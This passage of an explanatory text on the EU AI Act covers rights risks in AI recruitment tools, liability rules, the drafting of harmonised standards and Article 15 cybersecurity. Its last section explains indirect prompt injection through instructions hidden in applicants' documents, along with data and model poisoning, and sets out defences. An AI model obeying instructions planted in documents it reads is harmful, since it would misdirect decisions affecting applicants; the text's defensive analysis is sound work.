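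How the company closes the gap between men and women also matters. Giving less weight to career breaks changes a rule that applies to everyone. Adding points to every woman's score might produce the same shortlist, but it treats people differently because of their sex, which EU law allows only within narrow limits. In a risk management file, both would count as reducing the same risk by the same amount.

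### The critics' case against combining the two

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and argue that it can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the Act "risks delivering insufficient levels of both product safety or fundamental rights protection".

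They build their argument on three themes from the study of law and technology. The pacing problem is the law's difficulty in keeping up with technical change. The regulatory lens is how lawmakers' picture of a technology draws attention to some problems and away from others. Institutional path dependence is the tendency to keep using familiar regulatory methods. In recruitment, someone who pictures the software as a product will look for a defect and may overlook the employer's choice of hiring criteria. An inspector who has spent years on radio equipment may then have to judge whether marking down applicants for career gaps is proportionate.

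It is easier to see how combining the protection of rights and safety could harm rights than how it could harm safety. If safety did suffer, the most likely reason would be that one authority has to enforce both with the same staff, or that companies used to defending trade-offs between rights begin to defend physical hazards in the same way. The published article's warning is conditional and may not come true if guidance and enforcement improve.

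Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues made a more specific case against the Commission's original proposal in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021). They argued that fundamental rights have a special legal status, so anyone who interferes with them must show that this is necessary and proportionate for a narrowly defined purpose. The proposal let providers decide how much residual risk to rights was acceptable. Smuha and colleagues considered this a political question on which the public should have a say. They also objected that the proposal gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain or seek redress.

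The final Act meets some of these objections. It gives people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and, under Article 86, to ask the deployer to explain the role a listed-use system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, still conclude that the final text leaves critical tasks to providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress".

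### Four objections of unequal strength

Harm to rights is hard to measure. The rules for toys rest largely on quantities that a laboratory can measure. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, contrasts this with rights such as non-discrimination, whose content emerges afterwards through court cases. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the more modest claim that methods for managing risks to rights are immature compared with those for health and safety.

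Immature methods can improve, and providers can learn from a growing body of court cases. After decades of judgments, a provider should know that penalties for career gaps or part-time work often disadvantage women. Selection rates are useful for flagging practices that need justification, but they are not enough to establish whether a practice is justified.

**The harm falls on applicants, not on the employer that buys the tool.** The employer in the example receives 300 qualified candidates from either version of the tool, so it has no reason to complain or switch to a competitor. The women who lost a place never chose the tool and may not know that it ranked them.

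Product safety law has always protected some people who did not buy the product, such as pedestrians hit by a car with faulty brakes. Unlike those pedestrians, a job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software has no obvious sign of the harm beyond a rejection email, so the manufacturer may never receive the complaints that usually alert it to a defect.

**The harm may arise only when an employer uses the tool.** The retuned tool puts 140 women among the top 300, but perhaps only 15 among the top 50. An employer that interviews the top 50 would then have a much more unequal shortlist than one that interviews the top 300. The provider can test several cut-offs and warn employers about the worst, but it cannot check every criterion an employer might add, or judge whether that criterion is necessary for a job it knows little about. Smuha and Yeung criticise the Commission's approach on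 this ground, saying that it treats AI systems as stand-alone products, like toys, when they are embedded in larger social systems.

**The harm may be visible only across many decisions.** If ten employers of this size use the retuned tool and get the same rates, 100 women lose a place. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A woman who applies to all ten employers meets the same bias ten times, while ten human recruiters would probably have different prejudices.

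The product model has an advantage over equality law because it requires monitoring by a company that can compare results across many employers. Equality law usually deals with one applicant and one employer. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after sale, and only the provider or a public authority is likely to see results from many employers. To find bias by ethnic origin or disability, the provider needs sensitive data about applicants. The European Union rewrote the rules on this in 2026 in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete it afterwards. Deployers may do the same under similar conditions, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

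### Choices hidden in an accuracy score

A provider that reports only technical performance to avoid these problems still has to make judgments about fairness. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that require value judgments in meeting this requirement. Its example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer so rare that a system that always answers "no melanoma" would be right almost every time. The same choices arise in recruitment.

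The provider first has to choose how to measure accuracy. Suppose it measures how often its tool agrees with past recruiters, who shortlisted 120 women and 180 men from the same 2,000 applicants. A tool that rejected everyone would score 85%. If the first version copies the recruiters' decisions exactly, it scores 100%. The retuned version adds 20 women and drops 20 men, so it disagrees with the recruiters on at least 40 applicants and scores no more than 98%. Reducing the bias therefore lowers the tool's measured accuracy.

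The provider must next decide how to balance several metrics. It could average the accuracy score with the women's rate as a share of the men's. With equal weights, the retuned version scores about 93 and the first version about 83. If accuracy gets more than about 91% of the weight, the first version scores higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting metrics separately, because a combined score hides the weight given to each.

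A test sample can contain the right shares of women and people from ethnic minorities but very few women from ethnic minorities. If only ten of the 1,000 women are both over 50 and from a minority, the retuned tool would be expected to shortlist one or two of them, which is too few to show whether it treats them fairly. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, but someone still has to decide how narrowly to define those groups.

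Finally, the provider decides how well the tool must perform before release. It might require the tool to match an average recruiter, the best recruiter or an ideal of equal treatment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to help with procedure but leave these choices largely to providers. They want providers to document their value judgments as well as the statistics, so that an auditor can challenge those judgments. Documentation would not make the judgments correct, but an auditor would have little to challenge if given only a figure such as "98% accurate".

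### Safeguards around the provider's judgment

Annex C of CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, covers variation in the protection of fundamental rights and acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". In rights law, an interference is lawful if it is justified and proportionate. A criterion based on this test could require the company to show that the career-gap factor is necessary, however few women it excludes. But the annex is "informative", meaning guidance, so a provider can follow the standard without applying it.

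*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this kind of reasoning. The assessor starts with a general scenario, such as software that ranks applicants, and works down to a specific one, such as a tool that penalises career gaps when ranking warehouse staff. For each scenario, the assessor identifies the legal duties and rights at stake and weighs conflicts between them by proportionality. The assessor revises the conclusion if a new fact undermines it, such as evidence that career gaps do not affect warehouse performance. This method is closer than a score to what a court does, but two assessors may well reach different results.

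Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a listed-use system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. This helps because the provider cannot know each employer's setting.

The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "a narrow class of deployers". A city council would have to assess the recruitment tool. A supermarket chain would not, though it will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers that need both assessments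 can reuse parts of one in the other, and the AI Office is to supply a questionnaire.

Article 77, as amended in 2026, lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. The authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, request the documents from the provider or deployer. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Bodies that can already demand information directly from companies keep that power.

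This access could lead providers to remove the bias, or to record less in their files. A detailed risk management file is the triage company's best defence after a death, but in a discrimination case, a file that lists ten missing women as an acceptable residual risk may be the best evidence against the employer.

Equality and data protection law still apply alongside the Act, so a CE mark does not make a discriminatory shortlist lawful. Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a ranking of candidates that an employer follows without much thought.

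Under these laws, a court still applies the full proportionality test, which answers the criticism that the Act replaces rights with risk scores. The laws offer less protection against harm that nobody notices. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count as evidence of discrimination. The right to an explanation in Article 86 should help, but an applicant who learns why the tool ranked her low still does not know how it ranked the other 1,999 people.

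### Which harms the new liability rules cover

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. Compensation includes resulting financial losses, such as wages lost after an injury.

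If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. For example, if a man died because triage software ranked his heart attack as minor, and his family proved that the company had skipped the testing that Article 9 requires, the family would probably benefit from the presumption. But the AI Act's duties for listed uses start almost a year after the new liability rules, so claimants cannot rely on a breach of Article 9 until then.

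The women in the recruitment example are in a much worse position because, under the directive's recitals, discrimination, privacy infringements and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. If one of them developed clinical depression after the rejection, the directive would cover that type of damage, but she would still have to prove that a defect in the tool caused it. The company could also argue that the AI Act's rules on bias are meant to prevent discrimination, not psychiatric illness.

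The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have gone further. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would have covered claims under national fault-based law, and the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

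A rejected applicant is therefore left mainly with a claim against the employer under equality law, which does not depend on fault. Compensation can be small. In Germany, someone who would not have got the job even in a fair selection can receive at most three months' salary for the non-financial harm. Most of the women who lost a place in the example would face this limit, because the employer hires only one in ten interviewees. To recover the cost from the company that built the tool, the employer will usually have to rely on their contract.

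## The technical standards: who writes them and why they came late

Finished standards would make compliance easier for both the triage company and the recruitment company by turning the AI Act's general requirements into procedures and tests. The EU meant to have those standards ready more than a year before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It missed that date, and in 2026 it postponed the duties.

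### From the first request to the postponement

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. This request, M/593, covered ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The deadline was 30 April 2025, which would have given providers fifteen months to prepare for the first high-risk duties.

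The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. At first its experts based their drafts on a bill that the Parliament and the Council were still changing. In 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with a new request, M/613, which follows the adopted text. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* is a copy of M/613.

The European Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, though this might have saved JTC 21 time. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. Risk under the Act is about harm to people, whereas ISO management standards treat it as uncertainty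 about an organisation's own objectives, so a failed product launch counts.

The committee therefore started a new quality management standard. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the project's approval to October 2024, only six months before the finished text was due. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

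The first draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, six months after the deadline for finished standards. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* reports that the two organisations made it clear that speed was a priority. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the measures allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive first vote, and the target for delivery was the last quarter of 2026. That target still fell after 2 August 2026, when the duties for listed-use systems were due to begin.

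In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, or until the dates that now apply, whichever came first. Parliament and Council kept those dates but dropped the link to the standards, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards exist. In the recitals of the 2026 amending regulation, the European Union blames the delay on late standards and on the member states, which were slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

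### From draft to presumption of conformity

A draft European standard first goes to enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and have twelve weeks to vote and send the comments to the committee. Partner and liaison organisations can also comment, and JTC 21 has 17 of them. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

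EN 18286, the quality management standard, went through all these steps. Its enquiry ended on 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the committee did not use the October 2025 shortcut. The standard was published in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the Act.

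A standard creates a presumption of conformity only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, after assessing whether it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. Publication alone has no legal effect, because a text from private organisations cannot change how an authority must treat a company. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

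Without the postponement, then, the duties for listed uses would have begun on 2 August 2026 with one standard published and none cited.

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Its October 2025 draft defines quality, unusually, as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on design, data, suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents and monitoring after sale, and a non-binding annex on consulting people about fundamental rights. A triage company that follows the standard can be presumed to have sound procedures for testing its software, but the presumption doesn't cover whether the software misses too many heart attacks.

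For that it needs the standards on the system itself, which are further behind.

| Standard | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from May 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 is also preparing a guide, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, to how the standards relate to one another and to the Act. A provider cannot rely on the guide as evidence of compliance, because it will contain no requirements and create no presumption of conformity.

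EN 18286 took about 38 weeks to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. If prEN 18228 takes as long after the German comment period, the Commission will cite it in early August 2027, four months before the duties start for listed uses. Skipping the formal vote could save some weeks, but risk management is more contentious than quality management, and the comments may take longer to resolve. A provider that waits for the final text before designing its process will probably have too little time.

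### Engineers and questions of value

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the best-known objection to this way of making rules in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in the standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. They also pointed out that the European Parliament has no veto over harmonised standards.

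If JTC 21 wrote the 80% rule of thumb for selection rates into a standard, the provider of the retuned recruitment tool could presume that a shortlist with ten women missing was acceptable. A committee of technical experts would then have decided how much inequality the law tolerates. If the committee sets no figure, as in the draft on risk management, the provider decides instead. Parliament and Council left the question open when they wrote Article 9, so they decide in neither case.

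The committee's membership therefore matters, but the evidence about it conflicts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Consultants may explain part of the difference, since those who advise technology companies could describe themselves as independent.

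Outsiders cannot easily find out who the committee's experts work for. The committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings, participants are not to reveal who the others are or who they work for. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, it replied that it had no documents showing them.

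The European Commission defends a large role for industry on the grounds that writing technical specifications takes engineering knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. This is a good argument for including industry engineers on the committee, but a weaker one for letting them decide what counts as an acceptable interference with a right, because they have no special expertise in that question.

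EU law also gives other interests a place in standardisation. Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, and all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

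Their resources are modest. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU and ETUC €366,000, which has to cover standards on every subject. The Commission concedes that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) proposes lowering the barriers to participation, alongside later deadlines and financial support for companies. A faster timetable makes participation harder, because a trade union with one or two AI specialists has less time to read each draft.

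### The Commission's checks and the fallback

Supporters of the system answer that public authorities make the final decision. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems, but they do not vote or draft. The Commission has also chosen to have its own staff, rather than outside consultants, assess the finished AI standards.

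The officials work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources.

These criteria suit a toy standard such as EN 71-1, with its pull test and cylinder, but they are awkward for AI. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on resources and staff competence, as a quality management standard must, and the Commission cited the finished standard anyway. The draft on risk management raises a harder problem because it leaves each provider to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission may decide that this gives providers too much discretion, or it may accept that Article 9 itself allows it.

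The European Commission says it must check that a standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law, but has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. Where the law is vague, many different standards will match it.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it thinks the standard fails to meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This partly answers Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, since Parliament can force a review, although it still has no veto.

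As a fallback, the Commission can write the rules itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41. It can do this if, among other things, the standards bodies deliver late or their standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are also more binding, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

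The delay gave the Commission grounds to adopt common specifications, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Public officials would write the common specifications, which partly answers the objection about private rule-making. But those officials would need the same technical knowledge that JTC 21 took years to assemble, so the Commission's caution is understandable. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

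### Standards as part of EU law

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made harmonised standards look more like legislation than their private origin suggests.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a contractor had used crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, in a Dublin building. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the contractor sued the supplier. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. It stressed that the Commission monitors the drafting in detail and checks the final text.

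If a dispute depends on a clause of EN 18286, a national court can therefore ask the Court of Justice what the clause means. The ruling also made the Commission more careful. The Commission revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote instructions for officials who check standards, and now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It says it keeps improving its reviews to avoid legal challenges. This extra care protects the public against poor standards but leaves less room to approve standards quickly.

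The second case concerned public access to standards. Standards bodies raise part of their money by selling standards, so readers usually have to buy them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that the public has an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law.

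EN 18286 should now fall under that ruling, so anyone can ask the Commission for a copy. The Commission argues that drafts are different because they have no legal effect and are not yet part of EU law. Germany's DIN sells CEN-CENELEC's draft on AI risk management from €173.40. The Commission says it must also refuse requests for preparatory documents, such as minutes and experts' contributions, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

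This reading of the judgment is defensible, but it has the odd result that a group representing job applicants may have to pay to read the rules while it can still change them, even though it has a right to read them once they are final. Some national bodies are more generous. The Greek one, for instance, put the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) on its website.

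Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings when it complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to ensure that experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents were made public. In April 2026 the Ombudsman called Commission staff to a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026).

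She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), describes the Commission's review of standards as meaningful and notes its work to involve civil society. It also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggests how. The decision does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and the Ombudsman has no power to make CEN and CENELEC publish a list of who works for whom.

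### Two readings of the delay

The EU says that the requirements were sound and that compliance was a heavier burden than expected because the tools for it were late. The history of EN 18286 supports this. Work on the standard started late, for reasons that had little to do with how strict the Act is, and it reached the Official Journal within a year of its enquiry.

Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. She calls the changes of 2026 "more cosmetic than real". They gave listed-use systems sixteen more months and product-embedded systems twelve, which she regards as only a delay.

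"Cosmetic" is too strong a word for some of the amendments. The narrower definition of a safety component removes certain systems from the high-risk class, which matters more to their makers than any postponement. But Raposo has a point about the systems that remain. The EU left Article 9 unchanged, and a harmonised standard cannot weaken it, because the Commission may cite only standards that satisfy the law. The triage company can use a standard to organise its tests and records, but it must still collect thousands of recorded calls to test on.

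The slow drafting may even support Raposo's explanation. The standards may have taken so long partly because some of the Act's requirements are hard to turn into reproducible tests, in which case more time will help less than the EU expects. Quality management was the easiest subject to start with, since companies have followed standards on it for decades. The standards on risk management and cybersecurity will be a better test. If providers still struggle after the Commission has cited them, Raposo's explanation will look stronger than the EU's.

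## An AI assistant that reads outside documents: the cybersecurity duty

Cybersecurity is harder to standardize than quality management because it concerns people who want the system to fail. Article 15 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for building a system that can withstand them.

In this invented example, a company sells an AI assistant to a public office that receives 40,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Applicants upload payslips, leases and letters from their landlords. The assistant runs on a large language model, which is software that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The assistant reads the documents and sorts each application into one of three queues: ready to approve, incomplete or probably ineligible. A caseworker makes the decision but spends little time on applications marked ready to approve or probably ineligible. Annex III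 lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits, so the assistant is high-risk.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle.

Accuracy is how often the system is right. If the assistant puts 97 out of 100 ordinary applications in the queue an experienced caseworker would choose, its accuracy by that measure is 97%. The provider must declare the figure and the metric in the instructions for use, and choosing the metric involves the same value judgments as it does in recruitment.

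Robustness is resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies. The assistant should be able to handle a payslip photographed in bad light, or at least pass it to a caseworker. The Act lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as examples of how to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also prevent its biased outputs from distorting what it learns next.

Cybersecurity is resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that it differs from robustness in covering deliberate acts rather than accidents. They note that this conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts both as cyber threats. The conflict matters in practice because a certificate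 under the 2019 Act can serve as evidence that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

The required level differs too. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty on robustness is slightly stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers. In the benefit office, a smudged scan and a deliberately misleading letter can both send a family's application to the wrong queue. The duty would be stricter for the scan, even though the family loses the same money either way. The difference may matter little in practice, since Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable in both cases.

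The Act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle". A provider could measure how much an assistant's accuracy varies over time. Security is harder to treat this way because, unlike the choking hazard of a cloth bear, it can get worse without any change to the product. If someone discovers a new attack in March, the software that the office installed in January becomes less secure.

### Five kinds of attack or weakness

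Article 15(5) lists five things that a provider's technical solutions must address "where appropriate". The definitions below follow CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft standard on cybersecurity. The examples use an app that identifies garden birds from photographs.

| Attack or weakness | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the data from which the model learns | A prankster sends in hundreds of photos of robins labelled "penguin", and the app learns the mistake |
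| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates the model itself or a ready-made part of it | Someone alters an image model before the app's maker downloads it, so that any bird on a blue feeder becomes a penguin |
| Adversarial example or model evasion | Someone designs an input that makes the model go wrong | A photo of a robin, with changes too small for people to see, comes back as "penguin" |
| Confidentiality attack | Someone extracts information about the training data, the model or its instructions | Someone questions the app until they can tell whether it learned from photos of a neighbour's garden |
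| Model flaw | The model has a weakness in its design, configuration or implementation that someone can exploit | The app recognises ducks by the water around them, so a teapot beside a pond counts as a duck |

The first four are established terms in machine learning, but "model flaw" is not. Nolte and colleagues could not tell whether it meant ordinary coding errors or any property of a model that an attacker can use, and they asked for a standard to settle the point. The draft gives the term a broad meaning that includes "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", a phrase that could describe almost any language model.

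The list is also not exhaustive, so the provider has to recognise AI-specific vulnerabilities that are not on it. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with software that follows fixed rules written by people. A thief with a caseworker's password could still get in after such a replacement, so the stolen password is an ordinary security problem. A sentence in a letter that causes the assistant to change queues would have no effect on a program that only reads the number in the box marked "monthly rent", so that weakness is AI-specific.

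### Instructions hidden in the evidence

The persuasive sentence is an example of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone places instructions in material that a language model will later read, such as a web page or a document. A letter that should only confirm the rent might also contain instructions for how the assistant should sort the application. An applicant could add them to get faster approval. A landlord who wanted a tenant to leave could also add them, and then the tenant would be the victim.

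The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains why this is hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post that Computer Weekly dates to 8 December 2025. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could act as a command. Engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the company's instructions and the landlord's letter as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

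Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection, but the attack fits the draft's definition of model evasion, in which an attacker alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also has a clause on threats to generative AI models. An applicant can still be an "unauthorised third party" even though the office asked her to upload the letter, because her permission to submit evidence does not allow her to direct how the office sorts it.

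*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's list suits newer systems poorly because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points. Articles 9 and 13 partly make up for this. Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse, and Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers about known conditions that could affect security.

### From finding a weakness to recording it

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 divides the work into steps. The draft may still change, and the German comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026).

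The provider first establishes what the system is for, where it runs and what needs protection. For the benefit assistant, the assets include the model, the company's instructions to it and the applicants' documents. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats and links them. Here the vulnerability is that the assistant can mistake evidence for instructions. The threats come from applicants, landlords and anyone else whose text ends up in a file.

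After deciding which risks are relevant, the provider selects measures. For each of the five kinds of attack or weakness, the draft has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The company might use them against prompt injection as follows:

- **Prevent:** the model only fills in fixed fields, such as rent and income, and ordinary software applies the sorting rules.
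- **Detect:** the software compares the rent in the letter with the rent on the application form and flags any difference.
- **Respond:** a flagged application goes straight to a caseworker, who reads the original documents.
- **Resolve:** the company corrects the weakness, and the office sorts the affected applications again.
- **Control:** the office never refuses an application because of its queue alone, so that an attack that succeeds does limited damage.

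The preventive measure is the strongest of these because it limits a letter's effect to changing a number, so the letter can't determine the queue. It also makes the assistant less useful, since the model can no longer take into account an unusual letter from a doctor or a former employer.

The draft's clauses on testing cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and exploitation of the model, as well as red-team testing, in which people act as attackers. One clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. The company might run one test with people who know only what an applicant knows and another with engineers who have seen the whole design. Passing the first test would be little evidence that the system could withstand an attack by a dishonest former employee. Another clause covers the events during a system's life that call for testing, and the company would be wise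 to include any change of the underlying language model.

The provider also needs criteria for passing a test. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. Finally, the provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and gives the deployer the information the deployer needs. If the assistant is safe only when a caseworker checks flagged files, the provider has to state this in the instructions.

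### What the draft leaves to other rules

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity. It does not cover passwords, network protection, software updates or the security of the office's servers, although an attacker who steals a password can do as much damage as one who manipulates the model.

The legal duty is wider than the draft standard, prEN 18282. Under Recital 76 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account as appropriate. A company that followed a final version of prEN 18282 would therefore still have to show that its ordinary security was good enough. It might do this through established security standards or, for some products, through the Cyber Resilience Act. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a 2023 study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, concluded that general software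 security standards help with AI but have limits.

Article 15(5) also mentions only technical solutions, whereas the paragraph on robustness requires organisational measures too. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must still take organisational measures for security. The draft includes both kinds. This matters for the benefit assistant because two of its five measures depend on caseworkers.

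### How the results enter the Article 9 process

The draft's results go into the risk management system that Article 9 already requires, rather than a second one. In that system, the provider again decides how much remaining risk is acceptable.

The cybersecurity draft repeats the AI Act's definition of risk but adds a separate definition of cybersecurity risk from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers loss or disruption. A note to that second definition refers to harm to an organisation. If a competitor copies the assistant's model, the company suffers a loss but no applicant does. A tenant may lose her home, however, if a landlord's letter causes the assistant to send her to the wrong queue. Both events belong in the cybersecurity analysis, but only the second clearly belongs in the Article 9 file.

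An applicant who tricks the assistant into approving his own claim falls between the two, because he costs the office money, possibly without harming anyone's rights. Article 15(5) still applies because he has altered the system's output, but Article 9 gives little guidance on how much the company should spend to stop him.

The draft also lets the provider use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", because it does not exist yet or does not suit the system, as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. No one can yet make a language model reliably separate instructions from evidence, so the company could rely on fixed fields and caseworkers instead. The exception is sensible, but "reasonably" leaves room for arguments about cost, as it does in Article 9. The provider of a benefit system assesses conformity through internal control, so an outsider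 may not read the justification until something has gone wrong.

### Why attacks are harder to predict than accidents

The triage company could estimate its miss rate from old recordings because patients next year will describe heart attack symptoms much as patients did last year. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones, because an attacker looks for the weakest point, learns from each failure and tries again.

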